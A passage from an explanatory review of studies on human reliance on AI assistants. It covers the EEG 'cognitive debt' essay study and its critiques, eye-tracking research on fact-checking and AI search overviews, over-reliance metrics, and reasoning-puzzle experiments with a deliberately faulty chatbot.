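|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 16 minutes | 41% | 41% |
| ChatGPT, 24 minutes | 53% | 41% |
| Google, 16 minutes | 41% | 53% |
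| Google, 24 minutes | 53% | 53% |

The problems would have to be short enough for people with Google to finish in 16 minutes, and people with ChatGPT would have to spend any spare time studying their code instead of waiting. Setting a minimum and maximum time would not be enough. In *An Experimental Evaluation of an AI-Powered Interactive Learning Platform* (2025), everyone had to study for between 20 and 40 minutes, and one group still averaged almost nine minutes more than the other.

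## Essay writing with an EEG cap, and the dispute over it

Bergh and Vassar's students used ChatGPT in a single session. For *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) had people write several essays over four months. They argue that relying on ChatGPT builds up a "cognitive debt" that shows when people later write alone. They released the paper in June 2025, before peer review, and it soon drew worldwide press coverage.

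### Three essays and a swap

The participants were students aged 18 to 39 from five universities around Boston, according to Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?*. In each session they had 20 minutes to write a short essay on a question from the SAT, the US college admissions test, such as whether we should always think before we speak. Eighteen used ChatGPT (running GPT-4o) as their only source, 18 used Google without AI answers, and 18 had no tools. Everyone stayed in the same group for three sessions.

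Only 18 of the 54 participants returned for a fourth session, in which the ChatGPT users and the people without tools swapped conditions. They wrote about a topic from an earlier session.

| Name of the group in the paper | First three essays | Fourth essay | Earlier essays without tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-to-Brain | With ChatGPT | Without tools | 0 |
| Brain-to-LLM | Without tools | With ChatGPT | 3 |

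### What EEG connectivity is

EEG connectivity is a statistical relation between the voltages at two electrodes. It does not measure physical links between brain cells. Kosmyna and colleagues estimated it with a directed transfer function, which is based on how well recent voltages at one electrode predict the next voltage at another. In a much simplified version, with one electrode at the front of the head (*F*) and one at the back (*B*), the model is

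$$F_t = a\,F_{t-1} + b\,B_{t-1} + \text{error}$$

If *b* is zero, the back electrode adds nothing to the prediction from the front electrode's own past. The further *b* is from zero, the stronger the connection from back to front. The full method includes all the electrodes and several earlier moments, then splits the result by frequency, so two electrodes can be strongly connected in the alpha band and hardly at all in the faster beta band. A connection from back to front doesn't prove that the back of the brain sent a signal to the front, because a third area could drive both with different delays.

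A cap with 32 electrodes has 992 directed pairs (32 × 31) in each frequency band. The researchers counted the connections that were significantly stronger in one group than in another. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comment on*, a technical critique of the paper, that such counts do not show how strong the connections were in either group. If 60 pairs were stronger without tools and 30 were stronger with ChatGPT, the other 902 would show no clear difference, so it would be wrong to say that ChatGPT cut brain activity in half.

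### The first three sessions

Kosmyna and colleagues report that brain connectivity was strongest and most widespread in people who wrote without tools, weaker in Google users and weakest in ChatGPT users. This order did not hold in every frequency band. Stanković and colleagues note that the number of significant connections in the beta band was higher for ChatGPT users than for people without tools. ChatGPT users also had stronger connectivity than Google users in some bands.

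The clearest result came from interviews after each session, in which the researchers asked people to quote from the essay they had just written. In the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users had difficulty, compared with 2 of 18 in each of the other groups. A gap that large would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 such comparisons, so the small sample is not a serious objection to this result. By the third session, only 6 of 18 ChatGPT users failed to quote correctly, perhaps because they had learned to expect the question.

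The meaning of this difficulty in quoting is less clear. People rarely remember the exact words of a sentence they pasted, and Stanković and colleagues add that ChatGPT's sentences may be more complex and so harder to recite. They would have preferred to test whether people understood their own argument. The study's researchers did ask participants about their arguments but did not report the answers. Google users also had outside help, but they quoted their essays as well as people without tools did. This fits poorly with the idea that memory suffers in proportion to how much people delegate, and better with the idea that it depends on who writes the sentences.

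ChatGPT users also felt the least ownership of their essays, and people without tools felt the most. As with Bergh and Vassar's programmers, this may only reflect who wrote the text. Stanković and colleagues make the same objection to the paper's claim that ChatGPT users felt less "cognitive agency", because the interviewers asked about authorship.

### "Cognitive debt" and the data behind it

The debt metaphor comes from software. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) traces it to Ward Cunningham, who in 1992 compared shipping immature code to borrowing, because the team gains time now but has extra work later. Kosmyna and colleagues apply the idea to thinking. In their account, a person who repeatedly lets a chatbot do the hard part of writing saves effort now but becomes less able to think independently.

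Most of their data can't test that claim. The first three sessions compared connectivity, quoting and ownership between people who had a tool and people who did not, and the same differences could appear the first time someone uses ChatGPT. A debt would have to remain after people stop using the tool, so the evidence for it comes from the fourth session, mainly from the half of its 18 participants who had previously used ChatGPT.

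When the people who had given up ChatGPT wrote without tools, their connectivity rose, but not to the level of people who had worked without tools from the start. Kosmyna and colleagues interpret this shortfall, which was in the alpha and beta bands, as under-engagement. They also report that people who moved from no tools to ChatGPT had better recall. However, Stanković and colleagues found that the paper contradicts itself on this point: in its results section, the people who had given up ChatGPT quoted more accurately, but in its discussion, they quoted less accurately.

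Other researchers have since used the term in different ways, which makes the evidence for it look broader than it is.

| Source | What "cognitive debt" refers to |
|---|---|
| Choudhuri and colleagues | A possible spiral in which delegating makes students less able to work alone, so they delegate more |
| Margaret-Anne Storey, as described in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* | A software team's loss of shared understanding of its own system |
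| *Cognitive Debt* (2026), a mathematical model | A stock of AI-assisted work that a person could not reproduce, verify or correct alone |

In the third sense, a programmer who submits code she cannot explain has cognitive debt even if her abilities have not changed. A study could therefore find plenty of cognitive debt of this kind without supporting the claim about essay writers.

### Practice could explain the shortfall

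Before the fourth session, people in the group without tools had each written three unaided essays in the experiment, while the ChatGPT users had written none. The Australian Computer Society (ACS) reported criticism from Vitomir Kovanovic and Rebecca Marrone of the University of South Australia, who argue that this difference in practice explains the result. In their article, which PsyPost republished, they attribute the changes in connectivity among people without tools to growing familiarity with the task. They add that the former ChatGPT users did slightly better on their first unaided essay than the other group had on its first.

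Suppose connectivity on some scale is 50 when people write their first unaided essay and 60 when they write their third. Former ChatGPT users who score 52 on their first unaided essay are 8 points below people writing their third and 2 points above people writing their first. Only the 8-point gap looks like a cognitive debt. The comparison of first essays is not entirely fair either, because the former ChatGPT users were returning to a familiar topic.

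If Kovanovic and Marrone are right that practice raises connectivity, connectivity also becomes harder to interpret. Practice usually makes a task take less effort, so high connectivity cannot simply mean high effort.

Missing practice is still a disadvantage, especially for a student who was supposed to be learning to write, but it is not deskilling. To separate the two, researchers could add a group that does something unrelated for three sessions and then writes an essay alone. If former ChatGPT users did worse than that group, using ChatGPT would itself have done some harm, whereas if they did as well, they would only have missed practice. Measuring deskilling would also require an unaided essay from everyone before the first session, which this study did not include.

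The other half of the swap is also a problem for the paper's interpretation, because it means that using ChatGPT does not always go with lower connectivity. People who started without tools had higher connectivity once they got ChatGPT. Adam Green, a neuroscientist at Georgetown University, told Scientific American that this is the opposite of what one might expect. Kosmyna suggested that it may matter when people start using AI. Another possibility is that these people were comparing ChatGPT's text with what they remembered of their earlier essay, which takes more work than accepting a new essay.

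### Small groups and many comparisons

Stanković and colleagues calculate that a study of this kind needs about 159 people to have a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. The more usual standard of 80% would require about 100. With 54 people, the chance is roughly even, and with the 18 in the fourth session it is much lower. Small studies can find real effects, but their significant results tend to exaggerate the size of those effects. Some comparisons of essays on a single topic used only two to four essays per group.

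The number of electrode pairs adds to the problem. Even if two groups did not differ at all, testing 992 pairs at the 5% threshold would give about 50 significant connections on average in each frequency band. Neighbouring electrodes also pick up much of the same activity, so one chance difference between groups can appear in dozens of pairs and look like a network.

Kosmyna and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons, but Stanković and colleagues could not tell how consistently. Kosmyna's team did not give the share of false results they allowed, and they compared *p* values only with 0.05. They also capped the number of main tests at 1,000 without clearly explaining how they chose the tests, and did not report their results. The EEG findings may be correct, but readers cannot check them from the paper.

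The paper also contains smaller reporting errors. One figure shows a group that moved from no tools to a search engine, which was not part of the design. The discussion describes people without tools as more satisfied with their essays, although their ratings started below those of the other groups and never reached those of the Google users. These errors do not overturn the main results, but peer review should catch errors like them.

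### From connectivity to thinking

Even a reliable difference in connectivity would not show that one group thought better. Kosmyna told Scientific American that more connectivity is neither good nor bad in itself. It can mean that someone is deeply engaged, thinking inefficiently or overwhelmed. Stanković and colleagues suggest shifts of attention, changes of strategy and low motivation as other possible causes of a difference.

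Hand movements are another possible cause. In *Handwriting but not typewriting leads to widespread brain connectivity*, Van der Weel and Van der Meer (2024) had 36 students write words with a digital pen or type them, and found more connectivity with the pen. The words were the same, so hand movements may account for much of the difference. The study became a popular argument for teaching handwriting. In a commentary with the same title, Pinet and Longcamp (2025) question whether the study's methods and results support any conclusion about learning.

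The essay writers also moved differently. Someone who writes prose unaided for 20 minutes types almost continuously, while someone who pastes in ChatGPT's paragraphs mostly reads. Kosmyna and colleagues did not divide the sessions into stages such as planning and writing, so their averages mix these activities. A baseline of copying text on the keyboard, like the one Bergh and Vassar used, would have helped show how much of the difference came from typing.

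They also reported only connectivity, not the strength of the brain waves, so their results can't be compared directly with the theta/alpha ratio in the coding experiment. The project page for *Your Brain on ChatGPT* lists both gaps among the study's limitations, along with the narrow sample and the reliance on a single chatbot.

### No replication yet

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no peer-reviewed version of the paper, no direct replication and no published reply to Stanković and colleagues. Kosmyna and Hauptmann (2025) wrote in *FAQ for "Your Brain on ChatGPT"* that peer review had begun and could take up to two years. They had also collected data for a second study, on programming with AI.

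A separate team has registered a randomised trial that could test the part of the result about effort during writing. Its protocol, *Effects of generative artificial intelligence on cognitive effort and task performance*, describes college students doing an analytical writing task with or without ChatGPT while an eye tracker records their gaze and pupil size. The trial does not include a later session without ChatGPT.

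Other papers repeat the study's strongest claim. *PAUSE* (2026), which presents a tool that helps people reflect on how they use AI, notes that the study is a preprint but still reports "lingering effects" on people who later wrote unaided. It does not mention that this finding comes from the 18 people in the fourth session.

### What the paper claimed and what headlines said

AIwire's *AI Is Making Us Dumber, MIT Researchers Find* (2025) attributed to the researchers a conclusion they reject. The todatabeyond newsletter *MIT just Published the First Brain Scan Study of ChatGPT Users* called the results terrifying. Time was more careful about the sample size and the lack of peer review, but wrote that ChatGPT users "got lazier" with each essay. The users did copy and paste more, but this could equally mean that they had learned the quickest way to finish an assignment that didn't count for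 anything.

Kosmyna and Hauptmann asked journalists not to use terms such as "dumb", "brain rot", "harm", "brain damage", "brain scans" and "terrifying findings". Kosmyna told WBUR (2025), a Boston radio station, that the study measured how much data was flowing in the brain and did not show that anyone was stupid.

The researchers' own wording still contributed to some of the coverage. They used the phrase "accumulation" of debt in the paper's title and wrote in the abstract that ChatGPT users "consistently underperformed" over four months, but three 20-minute essays amount to only an hour of writing with ChatGPT in the experiment. In remarks to Time quoted in *MIT Study Finds ChatGPT Can Harm Critical Thinking Over Time* (2025), Kosmyna also warned against a "GPT kindergarten" and said that developing brains were at the highest risk. That worry may be reasonable, but the study's youngest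 participant was 18.

### What survives

The best-supported findings are about the writing session itself. People who let ChatGPT produce much of an essay remember little of its wording minutes later and do not feel that the essay is fully theirs. Their brain activity probably differs from that of people writing alone, since they are doing a different task, but the study can't show how much of the difference comes from thinking less.

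The evidence for lasting change is much weaker. The former ChatGPT users' connectivity rose as soon as they wrote alone, and lack of practice is enough to explain why it did not rise further. The group was also so small that the fourth session could have missed a real lasting effect. Larger randomised trials have since tested for such effects more directly, by taking the assistant away and measuring how well people do the task.

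## Fact-checking with right and wrong AI advice: where people look

The essay study could not show whether people noticed ChatGPT's mistakes, because an essay has no single right answer. This is easier to test with claims that are either true or false. In *Eyes Can't Always Tell*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) asked 54 people to judge 12 claims each while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. The claims came from a set of questions that need some reasoning, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, and each was shown with a passage of evidence.

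Each participant judged four claims without AI, four with correct AI advice and four with incorrect advice. The researchers made the incorrect advice by reversing the recommendation while keeping the length and format similar. After each claim, participants rated their mental load and confidence from 1 to 7.

| Average result | No AI | Correct advice | Incorrect advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated load | 3.56 | 3.18 | 3.38 |
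| Confidence | 5.22 | 5.93 | 5.79 |
| Correct decisions | 78% | 77% | 82% |

People rated their load lower with correct advice than without AI (*p* = .010) or with incorrect advice (*p* = .040). The second difference would not be significant after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction for three comparisons, unless the published value is already corrected. People were more confident with either kind of advice than without it. Accuracy did not differ significantly.

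### Advice that changed confidence more than answers

The advice seems to have had little influence on people's decisions. There were only two possible answers, so every wrong answer after incorrect advice matched the AI's. People answered incorrectly 18% of the time after incorrect advice and 22% of the time when working alone. Correct advice did not improve accuracy either. With only roughly 216 decisions per condition, each difference in accuracy has an uncertainty of about ±8 percentage points, so the study could have missed a modest benefit or harm.

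The study's design may have made people unusually careful. The AI was wrong half the time, no better than chance, and people may have noticed. The researchers also asked after each piece of advice whether it seemed correct, which may have prompted people to check the next one more closely. People have less reason to check a chatbot that is nearly always right.

Confidence rose by 0.57 points with incorrect advice. Some of this rise may be justified, because most people rejected the advice, and someone who finds a mistake in an argument can reasonably feel surer of the opposite view. Some may also be misplaced trust among people who accepted the mistake, but the averages do not separate the two groups. The rise of 0.71 points with correct advice is a clearer sign of unjustified confidence, because people were right no more often, and agreement from an adviser that is wrong half the time is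 not a good reason to feel sure.

### Fewer looks at the evidence

With correct advice, people fixated less often on the evidence and the rating panel than they did without AI. With incorrect advice, they looked at the evidence more than with correct advice and took longest to turn to the rating panel. Sun and colleagues interpret this as people putting in less effort when the advice was right and more when it was wrong.

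People with correct AI advice read less but were right about as often as people without AI (77% versus 78% of the time). They may have skipped only rereading that would not have changed their minds.

Making fewer fixations on the evidence also does not necessarily mean thinking less, because people spend some of their fixations on the advice panel. Suppose a person makes 50 fixations on the evidence when working alone. With advice, she makes 38 on the evidence and 15 on the panel. Her fixations on the evidence have fallen by 24%, but her total has risen to 53. If the advice mentions a fact from the passage, she may also be thinking about the evidence while looking at the panel.

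An advice panel does not always reduce the time people spend looking at the evidence. In *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists*, pharmacists looked at the main image for a median of 0.80 seconds both without help and with plain AI advice.

Comparing correct with incorrect advice is fairer, because both screens had a panel of about the same length. The extra fixations on the evidence suggest that people noticed a conflict between the passage and the incorrect advice. But fixation counts do not show the order in which people looked at things. Someone who returned to the passage after reading the advice could have the same count as someone who read the passage slowly the first time.

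Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, counted how often people's gaze moved between the advice and the evidence. They asked 56 medical students and doctors whether each of 24 chest X-rays showed fluid around the lungs. The AI advice was wrong for six of the X-rays. Half the participants could also open a card suggesting where on the X-ray to look.

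When the advice was right, people without the card moved their gaze between the advice and the X-ray about a third less often than when it was wrong, and looked at the X-ray for about a quarter less time. They also decided faster, so the share of time they spent on the X-ray did not change significantly. The same six X-rays had wrong advice for everyone, so these differences may have arisen because those images were harder to read. The researchers adjusted for this, but only with a rough difficulty score.

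People often failed to reject wrong advice even after looking back at the evidence. Those without the card switched between the wrong advice and the X-ray about six times and looked at the X-ray for 4.3 seconds, but rejected the advice only 51% of the time. Those with the card switched 8.5 times, looked for 5.1 seconds and rejected it 57% of the time. Han and colleagues do not treat this difference as evidence of better diagnosis. The fact-checkers rejected wrong advice much more often, perhaps because a contradiction is easier to see in a written passage than in an X-ray.

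Resulbegoviq, Hlebec and colleagues (2026), in *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content*, reviewed 23 studies with 778 participants and found no gaze pattern that held across text, images and video. Where other evidence helped explain why people looked longer, it more often pointed to difficulty, uncertainty or checking than to liking the content.

### Predicting correct decisions from gaze

An assistant could warn people before they make a mistake if it could predict the mistake from their gaze. Sun and colleagues trained seven types of machine-learning models to predict from gaze and pupil size whether a decision was correct. They tested each model on people whose data had not been used to train it, since a real tool would have to work for new users. Six of the seven models predicted correctly about 79% of the time, and the researchers conclude that gaze carries "robust information" about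 whether a decision is correct.

That conclusion does not follow, because people's decisions were correct 79% of the time on average across the three conditions. A program that always guessed "correct" without using the eye-tracking data would therefore be right equally often.

The researchers also report a score called F1, which combines precision (the share of "correct" guesses that are right) with recall (the share of correct decisions that the model finds). A program that always guesses "correct" has a precision of 0.79 and a recall of 1, so

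$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.79 \times 1}{0.79 + 1} \approx 0.88$$

The six models' F1 was also about 0.88. A model can therefore score high on both measures and still miss every mistake, which would make it useless as a warning.

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is more informative here. Suppose a model gives each decision a score *s* for how likely it is to be correct. If we pick one correct decision and one mistaken decision at random, then, leaving aside ties,

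$$\text{AUC} = P(s_{correct} > s_{mistaken})$$

An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means the model ranks every correct decision above every mistaken one. A model that always predicts "correct" gives every decision the same score, so its AUC is 0.5. The table includes results for a support vector machine, a standard method for sorting data into two classes.

| Claims | Decisions that were correct | Accuracy of support vector machine | AUC of support vector machine | Best AUC of the seven models |
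|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 79% | 79% | .49 | .62 |
| No AI | 78% | 78% | .41 | .61 |
| Correct advice | 77% | 78% | .44 | .55 |
| Incorrect advice | 82% | 83% | .46 | .61 |

The support vector machine's accuracy is almost the same as the share of correct decisions in every row, and its AUC is never above chance. The best model for all claims would rank a correct decision above a mistaken one about 62 times in 100. This signal is weak, and picking the best of seven models makes it look somewhat stronger than it is. Model accuracy was highest with incorrect advice, probably because people made the fewest mistakes there.

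Gaze may be a better guide to what people are inclined to choose than to whether they are right. In *Reading Decisions from Gaze Direction during Graphics Turing Test of Gait Animation* (2025), people judged which of two walking figures moved naturally. Their gaze carried information about which figure they chose but none about whether the choice was correct.

Hesitation may be easier to detect. *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation* (2026) reports that people switched their gaze between two images more often when they were less confident in their choice, and that this predicted their confidence with 66% accuracy. That 66% is more impressive than the 79% in the fact-checking study because the researchers balanced the two confidence classes, so always guessing the same one would be right only about half the time.

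### How advice changes the link between gaze and load

Sun and colleagues also tried to predict whether people would rate their load as high or low. The table shows the range of AUC values for the seven models, which used only gaze and pupil size.

| Claims used to train and test the model | AUC for predicting load |
|---|---|
| All | .51 to .69 |
| No AI | .52 to .68 |
| Correct advice | .52 to .60 |
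| Incorrect advice | .48 to .63 |

Most models predicted load better when there was no advice. The researchers conclude that the link between gaze and load changes with the advice condition. This is plausible, because someone working alone may look at the evidence for a long time because the claim is hard, while someone with advice may do so to check the AI. If so, a gaze-tracking assistant whose model was developed on unaided reading could misjudge people who are using AI.

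The evidence for such a change is limited, though. Each of the last three rows uses about a third of the data, so some of the differences could be due to chance. If the link changed a lot, separate models for each condition should also have done better than one model for all claims. The researchers tried this and got AUC values of .52 to .63, which is no improvement, although each separate model had less data to learn from. They did not try the more direct test of training a model on claims without AI and testing it on claims with advice.

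The separate models would also be hard to use in practice, because choosing between them requires knowing whether the advice is correct, and an assistant that could detect its own wrong advice could change it.

A questionnaire predicted load about as well as the eye tracker did. Before the experiment, people answered questions about their age, education, experience with AI and trust in technology. These answers alone predicted load with AUC values of .63 to .68, and combining them with gaze raised the AUC to between .73 and .79 in five of the seven models. But a person's answers were the same for all 12 claims, so they can only help identify people who tend to report high load, not the claim someone is struggling with. An assistant would need to identify that claim to offer help at the right time.

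Trust may also affect how much people use the evidence. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who felt more reliant on the AI used the underlying evidence less, but the correlation (−0.29) explains only about 8% of the variation in evidence use.

### AI answers above search results

The fact-checkers had the evidence on the same screen as the advice, but someone searching the web may have to scroll past an AI answer and open a page to find the evidence. *An Eye Tracking Study* (Allawati, McKay and colleagues, 2026) recorded the gaze of 36 people, mostly in their twenties, as they did ten search tasks, such as finding out how much the average American gives to charity each year. For each task, participants saw a copy of a Google results page with an AI Overview, Google's AI-written summary, above ten ordinary links. They had no time limit and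 could open the links.

| Average per page | AI Overview | All ten links |
|---|---|---|
| Fixation time, seconds | 27.3 | 14.8 |
| Share of fixation time on the page | 59% | 31% |
| Fixation time per word, milliseconds | 170 | 34 |

The AI Overview received five times as much attention per word as the links, partly because many people never looked at the lower links. It received only 1.7 times as much as the first link, which got about 100 milliseconds per word. People usually read at around 240 words a minute, or 250 milliseconds a word, which suggests that many participants skimmed even the AI Overview.

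The gap also depended on the task. When people had to recall or look up a fact, they spent 32.9 seconds on the AI Overview and 13.5 on the links. When they had to understand a topic, they spent 25.9 and 18.5 seconds, which was not a significant difference.

People still looked at the links mostly from top to bottom and clicked the first ones most. But every page had an AI Overview, so the study cannot show how people would have read the links without one. Allawati and colleagues instead compare their results with an experiment in *Providing Direct Answers in Search Results* (Wu, Sanderson and colleagues, 2020), where people saw result pages with or without a short answer at the top.

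| Page | Share of gaze on the answer | Share on the first link | Seconds on all links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links only (2020) | None | 31% | 12.5 |
| Useful short answer above links (2020) | 50% | 20% | 9.7 |
| AI Overview above links (2026) | 59% | 9% | 14.8 |

The first link's share is much lower with an AI Overview, but people spent more total time on the links than in either condition of the older experiment. The AI Overview may therefore have added reading time without much reducing the time spent on the links. But the tasks, pages and participants all differed, so the comparison can't show whether AI Overviews make people read the links less.

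The comparison within the older experiment is better because everyone had the same questions. People opened an average of 2.4 results when there was no answer at the top of the page and 1.6 when there was a useful one. With an answer that was on topic but unhelpful, they opened 1.8 and spent 60 seconds on the pages they opened, compared with 85 seconds when there was no answer. An answer box may therefore keep people from reading sources even when it doesn't answer their question. But only six people saw pages without an answer, and the statistical tests seem to have treated their 120 searches as independent, which would make the results look more certain than they are.

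People's pupils were almost the same size when they looked at the AI Overview as when they looked at the links, so their longer looks at the Overview do not show that they worked harder on it. Zubair, Alhassan and Bello (2025), in *From Queries to Prompts*, also found no significant difference in pupil size when 24 people searched for information with Microsoft's Copilot chatbot and with Google.

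The search study cannot show over-reliance either, because the researchers did not plant errors in the AI Overviews or test what people had learned. They also removed the source links from the Overviews because the links complicated the eye tracking. Eight people wrote that AI summaries need checking, and some said they had used the ordinary links to check them.

When AI answers include links to sources, people rarely open them. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) compares several chatbots and reports the most checking with ChatGPT, where people hovered over references about 22% of the time and clicked them about 12%.

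People may also check no more often when an answer is wrong. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people who saw plain AI answers did not check wrong ones significantly more often than right ones. When the display showed the overall uncertainty of each answer, they reported searching the internet for 51% of wrong answers and 40% of right ones. The fact-checkers could notice a conflict by reading the screen, but chatbot users usually have to suspect that an answer is wrong before they open its source.

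## Following wrong answers: how over-reliance is scored

Sun and colleagues planted wrong advice, which let them count how often people accepted it. Most measurements of over-reliance use this method. Researchers choose questions with known answers, give right advice on some and wrong advice on others, and record whether people follow it. People can follow right advice, reject right advice (under-reliance), follow wrong advice (over-reliance) or reject wrong advice.

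### Why the first answer matters

A count of the four outcomes can't show whether the advice changed anyone's mind. As *Explain To Decide* (2023) points out, a person and an AI may simply have reached the same answer. Schemmer and colleagues therefore proposed two measures that require people to answer once before they see the advice and again afterwards. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers the cases where the first answer is wrong and the advice is right:

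$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{cases where the person switches to the right answer}}{\text{all cases with a wrong first answer and right advice}}$$

Relative self-reliance (RSR) covers the cases where the first answer is right and the advice is wrong:

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\text{cases where the person keeps the right answer}}{\text{all cases with a right first answer and wrong advice}}$$

Someone who takes all the good advice and resists all the bad advice scores 1 on both.

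Suppose a clerk decides whether 100 insurance claims are valid. Her first answer is right for 60 of them, and an AI assistant is right for 80.

| First answer | Advice | Claims | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 48 | 48 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 12 | 3 | 9 |
| Wrong | Right | 32 | 28 | 4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Total | | 100 | 79 | 21 |

Her accuracy rises from 60% to 79%, although she accepts 17 of the 20 wrong pieces of advice. She would have got eight of those 17 claims wrong anyway, so the advice changed nine right answers to wrong ones. She switches from a wrong answer to correct advice in 28 of 32 cases, a RAIR of 88%, but keeps a right answer against wrong advice in only 3 of 12, an RSR of 25%.

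Her own judgement adds nothing here, since she would have scored 80% by always following the assistant. If she could tell perfectly when to trust it and when to trust herself, she would score 92%. Whether her habits help depends on how good the assistant is. If *a* is the share of advice that is right, *f* the share of right advice she follows and *r* the share of wrong advice she rejects, then on yes-or-no questions

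$$\text{accuracy} = a f + (1 - a) r$$

She follows 95% of right advice and rejects 15% of wrong advice. At those rates, she does better with the assistant than alone if it is right more than 56% of the time. If it were right half the time, her accuracy would fall to 55%.

*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines two simpler scores, neither of which separates good advice from bad. The clerk's agreement fraction is 93%, and her switch fraction, the share of disagreements in which a person adopts the AI's answer, is 84%. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) does separate them, by dividing RAIR by the share of right first answers that people abandon for wrong advice. Someone who always switches scores 1. The clerk scores 1.17, so she is barely more selective than someone who always switches.

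Outcome names also vary. According to *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), switching from a wrong answer to correct advice is called "appropriate reliance" in one scheme and "beneficial over-reliance" in another.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) found a pattern like the clerk's in a real experiment. The 240 participants judged whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. One group saw only the AI's verdict. Another also saw separate verdicts based on the photos and on the specifications, with an explanation for each.

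| | Verdict only | Separate verdicts and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice that people followed | 68% | 77% |
| Wrong advice that people rejected | 44% | 35% |
| Correct decisions | 62% | 67% |

The fuller display made people agree with the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. Accuracy rose because most of the advice was right. But both groups would have done better by always following the AI, so they showed under-reliance as well as over-reliance. Mishra and colleagues did not collect first answers, so they could not tell how many mistakes the AI had caused.

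In many studies, participants don't give their own answer before seeing the AI's, because asking for one may change the behaviour being measured. Someone who has committed to an answer may be less willing to drop it. People also often ask a chatbot before forming their own view.

### Reasoning puzzles with a faulty chatbot

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They ran three preregistered experiments with 1,372 people in total, including a small online sample that repeated the first experiment. Participants solved seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but the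 right answer is 5 cents.

In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult GPT-4o in a chat window. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong answer to each puzzle, chosen at random, with a short explanation. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access to the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong.

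These averages understate the effect on people who used the chatbot, because participants opened it for only about half the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. If those who left it closed did as well as people working alone, those who opened it solved about 92% of the puzzles when it was right and 19% when it was wrong.

The 80% figure presumably includes many mistakes that people would have made without the chatbot, because its wrong answer was always the intuitive one. People working alone got 54% of the puzzles wrong, while those who consulted the faulty chatbot got 81% wrong by the estimate above. The chatbot may therefore have caused about a third of their mistakes, or fewer if the people who chose to consult it were already struggling more. Recording people's answers before they consulted it would have settled this.

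The tempting answers may also explain why acceptance was much higher than the 18% among Sun and colleagues' fact-checkers, who could see evidence that contradicted the AI.

Access to the chatbot raised people's confidence from 65% to 77%. Confidence did not fall significantly among people who happened to get more faulty answers. Both groups were overconfident, by about 20 percentage points without the chatbot and 26 with it. In the third experiment, where people rated their confidence in each answer separately, they were about equally confident whether the chatbot had been right or wrong. Still, each 10-point rise in confidence was associated with 22% higher odds of a correct answer.

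### Who deferred most

Trust in AI was the most consistent predictor of following faulty answers. In the first experiment, an increase of one standard deviation in trust was associated with about 3.5 times the odds of following a faulty answer. The same increase in score on a two-minute intelligence test was associated with 77% lower odds. People who enjoy effortful thinking opened the chat less and solved more of the puzzles on which the AI was faulty. But when they did ask the AI, they were not clearly more likely to reject its wrong answers.

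In the second experiment, only trust predicted whether people followed the chatbot when right and wrong answers were counted together. Participants filled in the trust questionnaire after the puzzles, so the link could run in either direction. Someone who has just accepted several of the chatbot's answers may report more trust to be consistent.

### Time pressure, payment and feedback

In the second experiment, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. Everyone also attempted one puzzle without the chatbot, and accuracy on it was 47% for participants with no time limit and 33% for those with one. Those with the time limit did not consult the chatbot more often (50% of puzzles, compared with 54% for the others), and they followed 72% of its wrong answers, compared with 75%.

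Shaw and Nave conclude that AI can buffer the effects of time pressure, but in their data it raised accuracy without clearly reducing those effects. Under pressure, people who used the chatbot at least twice solved 71% of the puzzles when it was right, compared with 33% for people working alone. But across everyone with access to a correct chatbot, time pressure lowered accuracy about as much as it did for people working alone. Running out of time counted as a wrong answer, which penalised people for the time they spent typing a question. In Yu and colleagues' larger project, prompting alone took an average of 49 seconds.

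In the third experiment, 450 people solved puzzles online. Some received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. This group rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the other group. They also followed slightly more of its right answers. The researchers only tested payment and feedback together, so the study cannot show which mattered.

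| Puzzles solved | Neither | Payment and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 42% | 64% |
| With correct AI | 69% | 81% |
| With faulty AI | 31% | 46% |

Payment and feedback helped people most when they worked alone. People may therefore have rejected more wrong answers largely because they solved more puzzles themselves, rather than because they trusted the chatbot less. Compared with working alone, a faulty chatbot lowered accuracy by 12 points without payment and feedback and by 19 points with them. That difference could easily be chance, because each person solved only one puzzle without AI, but there is no sign that payment and feedback reduced the loss of accuracy.

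### Whether deferring is a mistake

Across the three experiments, people who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong followed its answer 73% of the time. Shaw and Nave count these cases as "cognitive surrender". They count the 20% of cases in which people rejected the chatbot's answer and solved the puzzle as "cognitive offloading". These labels describe thought processes that the researchers did not observe. A person who followed a wrong answer may have worked through the chatbot's explanation and found it convincing. Someone who rejected the chatbot's answer and solved the puzzle alone offloaded very little, in the usual sense of the word.

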